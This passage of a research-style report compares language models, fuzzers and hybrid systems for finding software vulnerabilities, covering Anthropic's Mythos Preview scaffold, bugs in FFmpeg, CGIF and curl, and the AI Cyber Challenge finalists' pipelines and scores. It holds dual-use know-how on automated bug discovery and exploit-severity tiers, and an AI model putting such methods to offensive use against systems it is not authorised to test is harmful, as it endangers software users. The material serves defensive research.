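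As with the OpenJPEG crash, coverage gives a fuzzer little guidance here, because the overflow depends on how much output has accumulated. An ordinary image could run the lines that add to the table, clear it and write the code without causing an overflow. Carlini, Lucas and colleagues therefore note that the bug could survive tests that covered every line and branch of CGIF. Opus 4.6 instead used its understanding of LZW to create an image that would break the assumption.

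Anthropic's team chose these three examples to show what language models can do that other tools can't, and they don't say how the model found the rest of the 500. Some may have come from the fuzzers they supplied. To make findings easy to confirm, the team looked for memory corruption, which crashes and AddressSanitizer reveal. They then had Claude criticise the crashes, remove duplicates and rank what was left. Anthropic's researchers validated the first findings and wrote the patches by hand, and the company hired outside researchers as the number of findings grew.

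### The Mythos Preview scaffold

Anthropic kept the approach simple for Claude Mythos Preview. Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities*, describe the following procedure:

1. They start a container, cut off from the internet, that holds the project and its source code.
2. They ask Claude to rate each file from 1 to 5 for how likely it is to contain interesting bugs. A file that only defines constants gets a 1, and one that processes raw data from the internet might get a 5.
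3. They start copies of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, running Mythos Preview. Each copy concentrates on a different file, beginning with the highest-rated.
4. Each copy gets a paragraph that amounts to "Please find a security vulnerability in this program."
5. The agent reads the code, forms a suspicion and runs the program to test it. It can add debugging code or use a debugger, and it repeats this as often as it needs to.
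6. It reports either that it found no bug or that it found one, with an input that demonstrates the bug and steps to reproduce it.
7. A final Mythos Preview agent receives the report and judges whether the bug is "real and interesting".

People then validate the most severe bugs before Anthropic reports them.

Anthropic's scaffold broadly resembles Cloudflare's pipeline, which also picks out places to look, sends many agents to search and has a separate agent check the results. But Anthropic's scaffold contains almost no security knowledge, and the model decides which files are risky and which kinds of bug to look for. Claude Code is also a large scaffold, so "a container and a paragraph" describes only what Anthropic's researchers added.

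One of the results was a 16-year-old flaw in FFmpeg, a widely used video and audio library. The H.264 video format divides each frame into slices, and FFmpeg's decoder records which slice each block belongs to as a 16-bit number, using 65,535 to mean "no slice". In a frame with 65,536 slices, one real slice gets that number, and the decoder then treats a nonexistent neighbouring block as real and writes outside its buffer. Ordinary videos use a handful of slices per frame, and years of fuzzing had missed the flaw. Carlini and colleagues don't consider it critical, because an attacker would struggle to turn it into a working exploit.

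Anthropic also compared models on about 7,000 entry points in roughly 1,000 open-source projects, running each model once per entry point. It graded the worst crash in each run from tier 1, a basic crash, to tier 5, complete control of what the program does next.

| Model | Tiers 1 and 2 | Tier 3 | Tier 4 | Tier 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, each | about 250 to 275 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
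| Mythos Preview | 595 | a handful across tiers 3 and 4 | (see tier 3) | 10 |

Mythos Preview produced more than twice as many low-tier crashes as either of the older models, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, and was the only one to reach tier 5. This fits the view that the model matters most. However, Sonnet 4.6 did about as well as the more expensive Opus 4.6, so a more expensive model isn't always better at finding bugs.

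Anthropic says of the new model's abilities, "We did not explicitly train Mythos Preview to have these capabilities." Carlini and colleagues attribute them to general improvements in code, reasoning and autonomy. If they are right, bug finding is a by-product of skills that developers want for other reasons. Even without training aimed at finding vulnerabilities, though, public code, bug reports and security articles in the training text could have contributed. Carlini and colleagues don't report an experiment that separates these influences.

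A model can't find a previously unknown vulnerability just by remembering it, because the vulnerability can't have been in the training data. The type of bug may still be familiar, though, as with the hand-written bugs in the AI Cyber Challenge.

### AddressSanitizer still decides

Even Anthropic's simple set-up uses a conventional tool, AddressSanitizer, to separate real memory bugs from hallucinations, which the model can't do reliably by itself. Carlini and colleagues write that AddressSanitizer does this "perfectly", and they had found no false positives in their FFmpeg work when using it as a crash oracle. In earlier work with Opus 4.6, Anthropic sent Mozilla 112 Firefox bug reports, and Mozilla confirmed all of them.

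They say they concentrate on memory bugs because these are easy to check, important systems use languages prone to them, the obvious ones are already gone, and the team has experience exploiting them. So the best evidence for minimal scaffolds comes from a kind of bug that already has a precise oracle. Heelan's experiment had no oracle, and a person had to pick out the real findings from a much larger number of false ones.

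AddressSanitizer reports an error only after an input triggers it, so the model still contributes by finding that input. For the CGIF bug, it had to come up with the right image.

### Redis and the limits of repetition

Sanfilippo's experience is useful evidence because he works on Redis rather than for a company that builds models. In the comment quoted at the start of this section, he wrote that he had found "tons" of Redis bugs in a couple of days with three open-ended prompts and a couple of shell scripts. He had tried weaker models without success.

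He recommends a pipeline that starts from a random file and asks a model to look for vulnerabilities. A second step then checks each suspected bug with a hard test, such as whether it causes an AddressSanitizer crash or gives access to a secret. He leaves out even Anthropic's ranking of files, but he keeps the test. He doesn't list the bugs, name the weaker models or say how many times he ran them, so his account is a practitioner's testimony rather than a measurement.

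In *AI cybersecurity is not proof of work* (2026), antirez argues that more computing power can't make up for a weaker model. Enough random attempts will eventually find a hash collision (two inputs that produce the same digital fingerprint). But repeated runs of a model, he says, soon exhaust the meaningful paths it can take through a piece of code, and after that the limit is the model's intelligence.

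This view is a claim about *d*, the probability that a model recognises a bug in code it is reading. Repeated runs can make up for a very low *d* (at 1%, 300 runs have about a 95% chance of finding the bug) but not for a *d* of zero.

Sanfilippo thinks *d* is zero for weak models on the OpenBSD bug that Anthropic showcased. In his tests, weak models reported the missing check and the integer overflow but didn't identify how the two combine. Somewhat stronger models were *less* likely to report anything. He suggests they hallucinate less but still can't find the real bug. This would explain how a small model could appear to beat a larger one, by flagging the right code for the wrong reason.

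Fort's test is evidence against the strongest version of this claim. GPT-OSS-120b, the model that Sanfilippo invites readers to try, recovered the whole chain when Fort gave it the function and some hints. One run with that much help doesn't show that the model could find the bug by itself. Sanfilippo's failed attempts don't rule that out, though, because a model with a 1% chance of finding a bug on each try will miss it in 100 straight tries about 37% of the time. A few failed runs could mean either that the model has the ceiling he describes or that it succeeds rarely and needs more tries.

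His practical argument doesn't depend on *d* being exactly zero. If one model finds 80% of the vulnerabilities in a program and another can find the remaining 20%, maintainers need the second model because attackers may have it. A cheap system can be good value and still leave maintainers exposed to attacks on the vulnerabilities it misses.

### Who ran the tests, and with how much computing

Anthropic sells the models it tested and ran most of the tests itself. It also supplied the figure of 500 flaws reported in Axios' *Anthropic's new model is a pro at finding security flaws* (2026). When Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, maintainers had fully patched fewer than 1% of the potential vulnerabilities the model had found, so the company withheld the details of the rest and published cryptographic hashes of some reports instead. A hash is a short fingerprint of a document. It will let readers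 check later that Anthropic had the report in April, but not whether the bug described in it is real. Carlini and colleagues acknowledge that their claims are difficult to verify.

Mozilla provides a partial outside check. *Partnering with Mozilla to improve Firefox's security* (Ben Asher, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) reports that Opus 4.6 found 22 vulnerabilities in two weeks, 14 of which Mozilla rated high-severity. LWN's *Firefox*, which summarises a Mozilla blog post, reports that Firefox 150 fixed 271 vulnerabilities found by Mythos Preview. Mozilla writes that it has found no category of bug that people can find and the model can't. The two numbers don't come from a controlled comparison, so a longer search or a better scaffold could account for part of the increase.

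Spending also complicates the comparison. Anthropic ran its scaffold about 1,000 times on OpenBSD for a little under $20,000, producing the showcased bug and several dozen other findings. The run that found the showcased bug cost less than $50, but nobody could have known in advance which run it would be. Several hundred runs on FFmpeg cost roughly $10,000. Launching hundreds of agents on different files helps cover a codebase, which is the same benefit Fort claims for many calls to a cheap model. Anthropic's totals don't show how many of the bugs a weaker model would have found with the same number of runs.

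### The curl scan

The least flattering result for Mythos Preview comes from curl, a data-transfer program that runs on billions of devices. In May 2026 curl's maintainers received a report from someone who had used the model to scan about 178,000 lines of their code. The report listed five "confirmed security vulnerabilities". After several hours of work, curl's security team accepted one, rating it low-severity. Three were false positives that described documented limitations, and the fifth was an ordinary bug. The report also described about twenty other bugs, with very few false alarms.

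Curl's maintainers had already used several AI tools on the code, including AISLE's. Over the previous eight to ten months, these tools had led to 200 to 300 bug fixes and probably a dozen or more published vulnerabilities. The lead developer concluded that the excitement about Mythos was mainly marketing, though he still considers AI tools much better than traditional code analysers. He also points out that the earlier tools had an advantage because there were more easy bugs to find when they ran.

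According to Fort, however, AISLE later found six more curl vulnerabilities that Mythos had missed and that received CVE numbers. If so, a shortage of remaining bugs can't fully explain Mythos's poor showing. Fort has an obvious interest in this comparison. AISLE's system also uses models from several developers, so the six bugs don't show that a cheap model would have been enough.

The scan also differed from Anthropic's procedure. Its notes describe sub-agents that read files in parallel and a main session that rechecked each suspected bug against the source code. They don't mention making curl crash under a sanitizer. It was a single scan, whereas Anthropic ran its scaffold about 1,000 times on OpenBSD. The result is good evidence that a strong model doesn't guarantee a thorough search, but it doesn't show whether Mythos Preview would have found the missing six with more runs and a way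 to test suspected bugs.

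## The view that models and tools need each other, and the systems built on it

Most teams in DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge settled on a third position, that fuzzers and language models miss different bugs, so a system should run both and let each use the other's partial results. Few teams held this view at first. Kathleen Fisher, who directs DARPA's Information Innovation Office, recalls in DARPA's *AIxCC* (2025) that competitors were initially "pretty skeptical" of AI and thought traditional program analysis would "win the day". All seven teams in the final used both language models and fuzzers.

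Trail of Bits, the security company that came second in AIxCC, lists among its guiding principles in *DEFCON AIxCC Stage Talk* that conventional software analysis works very well for certain problems and AI-based analysis for others. Zhang and colleagues, many of whom belonged to the winning team, expect better models to allow simpler systems. They still think combining models with conventional analysis will be useful, because models hallucinate and give different answers from one run to the next.

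### The final's rules and budgets

DARPA ran the contest with ARPA-H, the US agency for advanced health research. A semifinal in August 2024 cut 42 entrants to seven, and each finalist received $2 million to continue work on its **cyber reasoning system**, a fully automatic system that finds and repairs vulnerabilities. In the final, the seven systems ran for about 143 hours without human help, and DARPA announced the results in August 2025. Each team could spend up to $85,000 on cloud computing and $50,000 on model credits.

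The organisers sent out 53 challenges built from real C and Java projects and scored 48, leaving out five that had no fuzzing harness. Sixteen of the scored challenges were full scans, in which a bug could be anywhere in the codebase, and 32 were delta scans, which covered one recent change. The projects ranged from 16,000 to 4.9 million lines of code. Zhang and colleagues count 63 vulnerabilities in the scored challenges, 40 in C and 23 in Java.

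Teams could earn points in four ways:

| Submission | Maximum points |
|---|---|
| Proof of vulnerability: an input that makes the program fail | 2 |
| Patch that fixes the bug and keeps the program working | 6 |
| Verdict on whether a static analyser's warning is real | 1 |
| Bundle that links the submissions about one bug | 7 (or a loss of up to 7 if wrong) |

Apart from bundles, submissions lost value steadily, from full points at the start of a challenge to half at the deadline. Teams also lost part of their total for incorrect submissions. The penalties that Zhang and colleagues list fit a multiplier of 1 − (1 − *r*)^4, where *r* is the share of a team's submissions on a challenge that were correct. A team that was right 90% of the time lost almost nothing, and one that was right half the time lost 6%. For a team that was right 20% of the time, the formula gives a loss of 41%.

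These rules favoured hybrid designs. Early submissions could earn twice as much as late ones, and Theori (2025), the security company that came third, points out that a team's spending didn't affect its score. Teams therefore had good reason to run fuzzers and models at the same time, even if one of them proved redundant. This makes the popularity of hybrids among the finalists weaker evidence for the third view than it seems.

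Under the rules, a proof was an input that made the program fail when run through one of the supplied fuzzing harnesses, usually under a sanitizer or, for Java, the checks in the Jazzer fuzzer. Running out of time or memory counted as a failure. So even a system that never fuzzed anything relied on fuzzing harnesses and oracles that other people had written. In the delta scans, which made up two-thirds of the scored challenges, the system was also given the change to examine, which removed much of the searching that frontier models failed at in Semgrep's whole-file test.

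### The fuzzing pipeline

Zhang and colleagues sort the finalists' discovery methods into two pipelines. In the fuzzing pipeline, a conventional fuzzer finds the crash and models help it reach more of the program. No team used every step below, but together they look like this:

1. Before the contest, five teams collected old fuzzing inputs from public sources. They matched these to each fuzzing harness by measuring coverage or comparing file formats.
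2. The system starts many copies of the fuzzer, and in six of the seven systems the copies share their seeds.
3. A model reads the fuzzing harness, works out what kind of input it accepts and writes Python scripts that generate seeds.
4. When the fuzzers stop making progress, a model looks at code they haven't reached and writes an input meant to get there.
5. A model or a conventional tool supplies extra material for mutation, such as a grammar or a dictionary.
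6. A sanitizer confirms any crash, and the system sorts it into a group with similar ones.

A **grammar** is a set of rules for well-formed input. A fuzzer with a grammar for the database language SQL can replace one clause with another, whereas flipping random bytes would nearly always cause a syntax error. The university team Shellphish built a component called Grammar Guy, in which a model writes a grammar and then revises it based on which code the resulting inputs failed to reach. A **dictionary** is a simpler aid, a list of keywords and special values for the fuzzer to insert. Team Atlanta, the winner, had a model write dictionaries during the run, while three other teams extracted them with conventional tools.

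Step 4 can help even when a fuzzer starts with a good collection of seed files. Theori reports that its agent's inputs commonly reached new code in projects where the existing seeds had stopped adding coverage.

Shellphish also had models annotate the target's source code. These annotations can make a fuzzer count progress other than reaching new lines, such as a variable reaching a new value. In principle this helps with bugs like the CGIF overflow, which depends on how much output has accumulated, though the model would still have to annotate the right variable.

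Several teams improved their fuzzers without models. Team Atlanta and 42-b3yond-6ug, a team led by Northwestern University, used **directed fuzzing**, which favours inputs that get closer to chosen functions. Team Atlanta also used **concolic execution**, which records the conditions an input meets as the program runs, then solves for inputs that would take a different branch.

### The model-led pipeline

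In the model-led pipeline, a model suspects a particular bug and writes an input to trigger it. Theori's system, RoboDuck, is the most fully described example:

1. Infer, a conventional static analyser, and several language models search the code for possible bugs. The models read either one function at a time or large chunks that group related files.
2. A model labels each report "likely" or "unlikely" to be real. The system uses the probability the model assigns to each word, averaged over several tries, as a score between 0 and 1.
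3. An agent that can browse the source code examines the top fifth of the reports and discards those it considers false.
4. Another agent writes an **input encoder**, a Python function that turns meaningful values, such as a username and a password, into the bytes the fuzzing harness expects. The agent tests it by pausing the program and checking that each value has arrived in the right variable.
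5. A final agent uses the encoder to write inputs that should trigger the bug. It can put questions to two other agents, one that reads the source code and one that runs a debugger.
6. The system runs each input and accepts it as a proof only if the program crashes.

Steps 2 and 3 are necessary because most of the reports are wrong. Theori puts Infer's false-positive rate in its workflow at around 99.9%, so 10,000 such reports would contain about ten real bugs. Scoring a report costs about $0.001, and having an agent examine it costs about $0.50. Sending all 10,000 to the agent would cost $5,000, while scoring them all and examining the top 2,000 costs about $1,010. The contest's model budget was roughly $940 per challenge, so Theori also capped spending on each task. A real bug with a low score may never reach the agent.

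Delta scans make this much cheaper. In those, RoboDuck gives the change itself to two agents and gets far fewer false positives.

The team All You Need Is A Fuzzing Brain, usually shortened to Fuzzing Brain, relied more on repeated attempts. *All You Need Is A Fuzzing Brain* (Sheng, Xu and colleagues, 2025) describes its basic method for delta scans. A model receives the change and the fuzzing harness's source code, then writes a Python script that creates one input file. The system runs the file under a sanitizer. If nothing crashes, the model gets the program's output and a list of the functions and branches that ran, with three lines of code on either side, and tries again. After five failures, the system moves on to another model. A more advanced version creates five files per attempt.

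This loop still needs conventional analysis of which code the fuzzing harness can reach. In one practice round, the team used up its OpenAI credits, largely because it had assigned models to harnesses that could not reach the faulty code, so those attempts would have failed however well the models reasoned. All You Need Is A Fuzzing Brain (2025) lists static analysis of reachable code among the remedies.

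Theori wrote that no other team used models to write triggering inputs directly. Zhang and colleagues, who later read all seven codebases, found that five of the seven teams did. Trail of Bits, one of the five, skipped the list of candidate bugs and let its agent decide what to attack. Lacrosse, one of the two that did not, used its list to write patches.

### How each pipeline feeds the other

Failed inputs from a model can be useful to a fuzzer. Suppose a model writes a valid image file whose width is slightly too small to cause an overflow. The file is still a good seed, because it satisfies the format's rules and the fuzzer can try thousands of nearby widths in seconds. Five teams passed model-written inputs to their fuzzers. Fuzzing Brain kept its failed inputs in a folder that libFuzzer also used, and deleted them after ten minutes to keep the folder small. Theori sometimes saw a fuzzer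 use such inputs to crash the program before the agent that wrote them could.

This doesn't work when a file has a checksum, as in the earlier example, but a model could write a generator that recomputes the checksum after each change. Team Atlanta had models write generators and mutators as well as single files.

Fewer teams passed results from the fuzzer to the model. Team Atlanta, Theori and Shellphish gave their models fuzzer coverage data. They also passed on inputs that had reached a suspicious function without triggering the bug, so that an agent could focus on the remaining conditions. This should help with bugs like the OpenJPEG crash described earlier, where reaching the right function wasn't enough.

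The claim that the pipelines *need* each other is stronger than the claim that both are useful. Suppose a fuzzer finds half of a set of bugs, a model finds half, and their misses are unrelated. Running them side by side without sharing information would find 1 − 0.5 × 0.5, or 75%, of the bugs. To show that sharing information matters, a team would have to run the pipelines with and without it on the same budget. Zhang and colleagues did not run this test, and they list that as a limitation. Theori's observation shows that sharing information sometimes speeds up a discovery, but not how many bugs the system would have missed without it.

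### Seven teams, from tool-led to model-led

The table orders the systems by the size of the model's role, from smallest to largest. The order of the middle entries is debatable.

| Team and system | What the models did | Spent on models | Spent on computing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 42-b3yond-6ug, BugBuster | Seeds, patches and small side jobs | $1,100 | $38,700 |
| Lacrosse, Lacrosse | Seeds, lists of suspected bugs, patches | $600 | $7,100 |
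| Trail of Bits, Buttercup | Seeds, triggering inputs and patches, in fixed workflows | $21,100 | $18,500 |
| Team Atlanta, Atlantis | Nearly every technique, alongside many conventional ones | $29,400 | $73,900 |
| Shellphish, Artiphishell | Similar breadth, with more work on grammars | $2,900 | $54,900 |
| Theori, RoboDuck | Most steps, with fuzzing as a backup | $11,500 | $20,300 |
| Fuzzing Brain, FuzzingBrain | Almost everything, with only a basic fuzzer | $12,200 | $63,200 |

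The share of its budget that a team spent on models is a poor guide to how much it wanted them to do. Trail of Bits deliberately limited what its models did, yet spent 53% of its total on them, the largest share of any team. Fuzzing Brain spent 16% because it ran its many parallel attempts on about 100 virtual machines.

**42-b3yond-6ug** prioritised reliability. In *Two-year Recap*, a core member explains that the semifinal system scored nothing on one or two challenges because it failed to build the projects. The team then adopted the principle "Keep It Simple & Stable". BugBuster runs three kinds of fuzzer: a customised one for C, the standard libFuzzer set-up for C and Java, and directed fuzzers for delta scans. Models write seeds and patches, choose starting files for unfamiliar projects and judge some static-analysis warnings. The team was cautious about models mainly because it wanted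 a system that could run for days without breaking.

**Lacrosse** updated a cyber reasoning system that was nearly ten years old. According to Trail of Bits' *AIxCC finals*, a summary of interviews with the teams, it ran 300 to 500 fuzzing agents under a controller called Optimus Zero. Fuzzers found all its proofs of vulnerability. Several models voted on which suspected bugs were real, and a cheap model tried to write each patch before a more expensive one took over.

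**Trail of Bits** broke the work into fixed steps and used models only where it thought conventional tools fell short. Its engineers believed mid-tier models would be enough for well-defined tasks, so they avoided reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Infosecurity Magazine's *#DEFCON* lists Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini among the models used. Trail of Bits (2025) reports more than 100,000 model requests, at most about 20 cents each. The team's second-place finish with these models supports AISLE's argument that a good system can make up for a weaker model, though none of them was as small as the cheapest ones Fort tested.

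Team Atlanta added any technique that found something the others didn't. Its system, Atlantis, had several independent bug-finding modules that shared seeds, concolic execution for both languages, and eight patching agents. It was also the only team to use a model it had fine-tuned, a version of Meta's Llama that picked out relevant code for the patching agents. Atlantis won by a wide margin, but it included nearly everything, so it's hard to tell from the win which parts mattered.

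**Shellphish** had a similar ambition and built 53 components, along with its own software to coordinate them. Its low spending on models may be misleading, because the team reported after the final that its model budget had been misconfigured.

**Theori** chose an "LLM-first" design, partly because the system would improve as models did. Sanfilippo makes a similar case for letting the model do the work. Theori had moved in this direction since the semifinal. Its *Winning the AIxCC Qualification Round* describes the semifinal system as focused on merging traditional techniques with frontier models. Tyler Nighswander, who led the team, told reporters that the system "would still function" without "the non-AI part".

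That is plausible if "the non-AI part" means the fuzzers and Infer, since RoboDuck can go from source code to a proof without them. It can't be true of all the conventional tools, because RoboDuck needs a compiler, a debugger and an automatic crash check. Without that check, it couldn't tell a proof from a failed attempt. Theori hasn't published a run with the fuzzers turned off, so it's unknown how well the system would work without them.

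Even this model-led design depended heavily on engineering. Theori says that the main failures in testing came from supporting software, such as scheduling and builds, and that its agents use dedicated code-browsing tools instead of a general command line. Theori's *Inside the brain of a hacking robot* (2025) adds that building such agents still takes a lot of human effort.

**Fuzzing Brain** relied most on models. It ran ten model-based strategies for finding proofs and 13 for writing patches, and its only conventional fuzzer was libFuzzer. Trail of Bits estimates that about 90% of the system's proofs came from direct model reasoning, but calls its own descriptions of the teams a "best guess" from interviews. The team's paper, by Sheng and colleagues, gives no such percentage for proofs, but reports that in three practice rounds the model strategies found nearly all of them and libFuzzer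 only one or two. The paper's 90% figure is the share of the system's code that the team wrote with help from models.

Either way, the figure overstates how much the models were needed. Most of the proofs came in the first 30 minutes, so models got credit for any bug that libFuzzer would have found an hour later. The team also gave libFuzzer at most half of the time and didn't try stronger fuzzers such as AFL++, which Sheng and colleagues later regretted. The figure is good evidence that models found proofs quickly, but weaker evidence that fuzzers couldn't have found them.

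### From crash reports to patches

A crash gives a patching model two useful things: a sanitizer report that shows where the program failed, and an input that can test a fix. Most teams used them in the same loop:

1. The model reads the crash report and searches the code. In four systems, a separate agent works out the underlying cause first.
2. The model writes a patch.
3. The system builds the patched program, runs the proof on it again and, except in 42-b3yond-6ug's case, runs the project's own tests.
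4. If anything fails, the error goes back to the model for another attempt.

Testing a patch against one proof isn't enough, because the patch can block that input and leave the bug in place. The organisers tested each patch against every team's proofs for the bug, so a narrow fix could fail on a rival's input. Trail of Bits tried up to 15 proofs per sanitizer and Shellphish up to 20 per vulnerability. RoboDuck retested its patches whenever a fuzzer or an agent found a new proof of the same bug, and restarted the patching process if a patch failed. Shellphish also fuzzed the patched program for five minutes.

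A missing parameter in a function call made Fuzzing Brain's patching processes crash silently, and the system submitted many patches without testing them against known proofs. Only 14 of its 60 counted patches were correct, compared with 31 of 37 for Team Atlanta. The comparison is imperfect, because Zhang and colleagues trace most of the errors to bursts of bad submissions on one or two challenges and suspect poor removal of duplicates. Still, testing against the proofs would have stopped at least some of the bad patches from being submitted.

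Theori, Fuzzing Brain and Lacrosse also submitted a limited number of patches for suspected bugs they couldn't trigger. Theori waited at least 45 minutes before sending them, Fuzzing Brain waited until half the time had passed, and Lacrosse waited until 30 minutes before the deadline. Fuzzing Brain tested these patches only by fuzzing the patched program for 60 seconds and rejecting the patch if a crash appeared. A minute without a crash is weak evidence that the patch works, because the fuzzer may not have reached the bug in the unpatched program either.

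Proofs helped less with the static analysers' warnings. The organisers sent 13, of which five were false. Team Atlanta and Trail of Bits confirmed a warning only when it matched a proof they already had. This gave them no way to label a warning false, because failing to find a crash doesn't show that the code is safe.

### Removing duplicates

Under the scoring rules, a duplicate proof of a bug reduced a team's score only slightly, by replacing the earlier submission with a later, less valuable one, but a duplicate patch lowered the team's accuracy. Teams therefore submitted proofs as soon as they had them and were more careful with patches.

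Fuzzing Brain treated two proofs as duplicates if the program crashed at the same file and line. If the locations differed, it gave both crash reports to three models and merged the proofs if at least two classified them as having the same cause. 42-b3yond-6ug tried using a model to identify duplicates, but it merged bugs with different causes, as did the organisers' method of matching call stacks.

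The team instead removed duplicates at the patching stage by testing each patch against the other bugs' proofs. Suppose patch A fixes crash 1 and patch B fixes crash 2. If A also stops crash 2 and B also stops crash 1, the system treats the two as the same bug and submits only one patch. Requiring both results reduces the risk of merging unrelated bugs when one patch is broad enough to stop both crashes. Team Atlanta, Trail of Bits and Shellphish used a related method that calculated the smallest set of patches that would stop every known proof. In all four systems, a model wrote the patches, but the evidence that two crashes share a cause comes from running the patched program.

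## How much fuzzing finds without a language model

If a fuzzer alone finds nearly all the bugs that a hybrid system finds, the model adds little except speed. Google (2023) reported that since 2016 its OSS-Fuzz service had found more than 10,000 security vulnerabilities and verified their fixes. But nobody was searching the same code with a model during most of those years, so this total can't show what a model would have added. Two comparisons published in 2026 are more useful because each tests a fuzzer and systems that use models on the same software.

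### The fuzzing-only baseline

The AI Cyber Challenge's records show which planted bugs each finalist found, but not why it missed the others. Its technique may have been too weak, or its servers may have crashed. Zhang and colleagues therefore ran a plain fuzzer on the same bugs under laboratory conditions to see which ones a finalist should have been able to find.

Zhang and colleagues' baseline ran many copies of a fuzzer that shared seeds, without a language model. For each fuzzing harness that could reach a planted bug, the fuzzer had 16 processor cores for up to six hours and stopped early if it found every planted bug there. They kept the final's OSS-Fuzz settings, repeated the experiment three times and counted a bug if any run found it. The three runs used 8,906 core-hours.

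The fuzzer found 34 of the 63 planted bugs, or 54%. The table shows how many more the seven finalists found between them:

| Language | Planted bugs | Fuzzer alone | Finalists but not the fuzzer | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C | 40 | 30 | 8 | 2 |
| Java | 23 | 4 | 14 | 5 |
| Total | 63 | 34 | 22 | 7 |

The fuzzer found 75% of the C bugs and 17% of the Java bugs. Zhang and colleagues give three reasons for the gap. Java programs tend to expect more structured inputs, such as XML documents. Many of the Java bugs made the program hang or run out of memory, which hinders a fuzzer. The default seeds for the Java projects were also worse. *More CPUs Won't Find More Bugs*, by the winners, Team Atlanta, gives a similar account. While designing its system, the team realised that running more copies of Jazzer, the standard Java fuzzer, wouldn't be enough, because random changes couldn't produce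 the structured inputs that the hard bugs required.

Seven systems together found the 22 extra bugs. Six of the finalists each found 7 to 16 bugs that the baseline missed.

It's also unclear how many of the 22 required a model. Lacrosse earned only 1.5 points for proofs, so it can't be one of the six, and 42-b3yond-6ug must be. That team's models wrote seeds but never tried to trigger a particular bug, yet its system found at least seven bugs that the baseline missed. The seeds or its customised fuzzers may explain this. Zhang and colleagues credit models with most of the 22, because few teams improved their fuzzers in other ways. They add that Trail of Bits, Theori and Fuzzing Brain combined mostly basic fuzzing with models and still found several bugs that fuzzing alone had missed. Their inference is reasonable, but nobody has tested it by removing the models from these systems.

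The finalists also missed bugs that plain fuzzing could find. DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025) reports that they found 54 planted bugs. If the fuzzing baseline missed 22 of these, the other 32 were among the 34 it found, so the finalists missed two that the fuzzer found.

### Aim, input formats and logical constraints

Zhang and colleagues attribute the extra finds to three abilities, one of which is targeting specific code. Of the 22 bugs, 15 were in delta scans, where a model can read the code change and write an input for it, while an ordinary fuzzer has no information about which lines are new. In two curl challenges, the program reached the vulnerable code through function pointers, which are variables that hold the address of the function to call. Function pointers make it hard to tell from the source code which function will run,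 but the finalists still found the bugs.

Knowing where to look seems to have mattered a lot. If the five Java bugs that neither side found were all in full scans, as Zhang and colleagues' discussion implies, the baseline found 21 of 33 bugs in full scans (64%) and 13 of 30 in delta scans (43%). The finalists found 15 of the 17 delta-scan bugs that the baseline missed, but only 7 of the 12 in full scans. However, the delta scans were a favourable test for models because the changes that contained bugs ran from 163 to 1,407 lines, which fits easily in a prompt. Some changes without planted bugs were far longer, one over a million lines.

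Directed fuzzing can steer a fuzzer toward chosen code without a language model. Team Atlanta and 42-b3yond-6ug both used it, but every delta-scan bug they found was also found by at least one system without it. This is some evidence that the models' reading of the code was what helped find the bugs, though it comes from only two systems. Directed fuzzing might also have found some of the shared bugs sooner, which a count of unique finds wouldn't show.

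Models could also work out complex input formats from the source code and produce inputs in them. Curl's fuzzing harness, for example, expects a series of records, each with a type, a length and then the data. Triggering other bugs required a PDF file with a particular kind of embedded form, or a valid Excel spreadsheet.

Models also helped with **logical constraints**, conditions that an input must satisfy before the program runs the faulty code. Some programs first decompressed the input, decoded it as a web address or compared it with a text pattern, and others tested a mathematical condition. Like the checksum in the earlier example, these steps can leave a fuzzer with no sign that an input is getting closer to the faulty code.

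The two C bugs that nobody found were in curl, and reaching them required chains of cryptographic steps, such as encrypting data and then encoding the result. Zhang and colleagues think the models made small errors that accumulated along the way, and that checking each step with a tool could help.

The Java failures had a different cause. One fuzzing harness for PDFBox, a library that reads PDF files, could reach six bugs that made the program hang or exhaust its memory. The fuzzer kept hitting a shallow hang that prevented it from reaching deeper bugs. Hangs also produce nearly identical reports, so systems that remove duplicates treated different bugs as one. No finalist tried patching the shallow hang during the run to get past it.

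### What the baseline got for free

People had already written the fuzzing harnesses, which helped a lot. CERT Polska's *Autonomous fuzzing process under LLM supervision* (2026) calls the many hours of preparation before each run fuzzing's one drawback. The contest also guaranteed that a harness could reach each planted bug, and ordinary software comes with no such guarantee. In 2023 OSS-Fuzz covered only about 30% of a project's code on average. If bugs were spread evenly over the code, and a fuzzer found 54% of those it could reach, it would find about 16% of all the bugs. This is only a rough illustration, but it suggests that better harnesses could matter more than longer runs. Google (2024) describes one example, the model-written harness that exposed the old OpenSSL bug.

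The researchers also knew which fuzzing harnesses led to planted bugs, and the finalists didn't. The 48 scored challenges had about 780 harnesses, counting a project's harnesses once for each challenge it appeared in. Fuzzing each on 16 cores for six hours would take roughly 75,000 CPU-hours, about 25 times as many as one run of the baseline used. At an assumed 5 cents per CPU-hour, that would cost about $3,700, a small part of each finalist's computing budget. So knowing which harnesses to fuzz saved a lot of computing, but a finalist could have paid to fuzz them all.

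The organisers planted mostly simple bugs in three C projects, Wireshark, shadowsocks and systemd, because they wanted to test patching and the removal of duplicates as well as discovery. The five shadowsocks bugs were the same kind of buffer overflow at different lines of one function. The three projects contained 21 of the 40 C bugs. If the baseline found all 21, it found only 9 of the other 19.

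Fuzzing might also have found more bugs with a longer run, another fuzzer or the teams' private seed collections, as Zhang and colleagues acknowledge. The count of 34 is therefore an estimate for one ordinary set-up with harnesses supplied, not a general measure of what fuzzing can do.

### Why the scoreboard doesn't measure technique

The final scores are a poor way to compare tool-led systems with model-led ones because they mostly reflect other things. This table gives the points after penalties for inaccurate submissions. It omits verdicts on static-analysis warnings, which earned each team less than 10 points.

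| Team | Proofs | Patches | Bundles | Lost to penalties | Final score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Team Atlanta | 79.6 | 171.0 | 136.2 | 0.4 | 392.8 |
| Trail of Bits | 52.4 | 100.9 | 65.1 | 0.6 | 219.4 |
| Theori | 54.3 | 101.6 | 49.8 | 16.3 | 210.7 |
| Fuzzing Brain | 52.3 | 68.8 | 26.4 | 13.5 | 153.7 |
| Shellphish | 47.8 | 54.3 | 25.3 | 0.1 | 135.9 |
| 42-b3yond-6ug | 70.1 | 14.2 | 11.0 | 0.3 | 105.0 |
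| Lacrosse | 1.5 | 4.9 | 3.2 | 1.1 | 9.6 |

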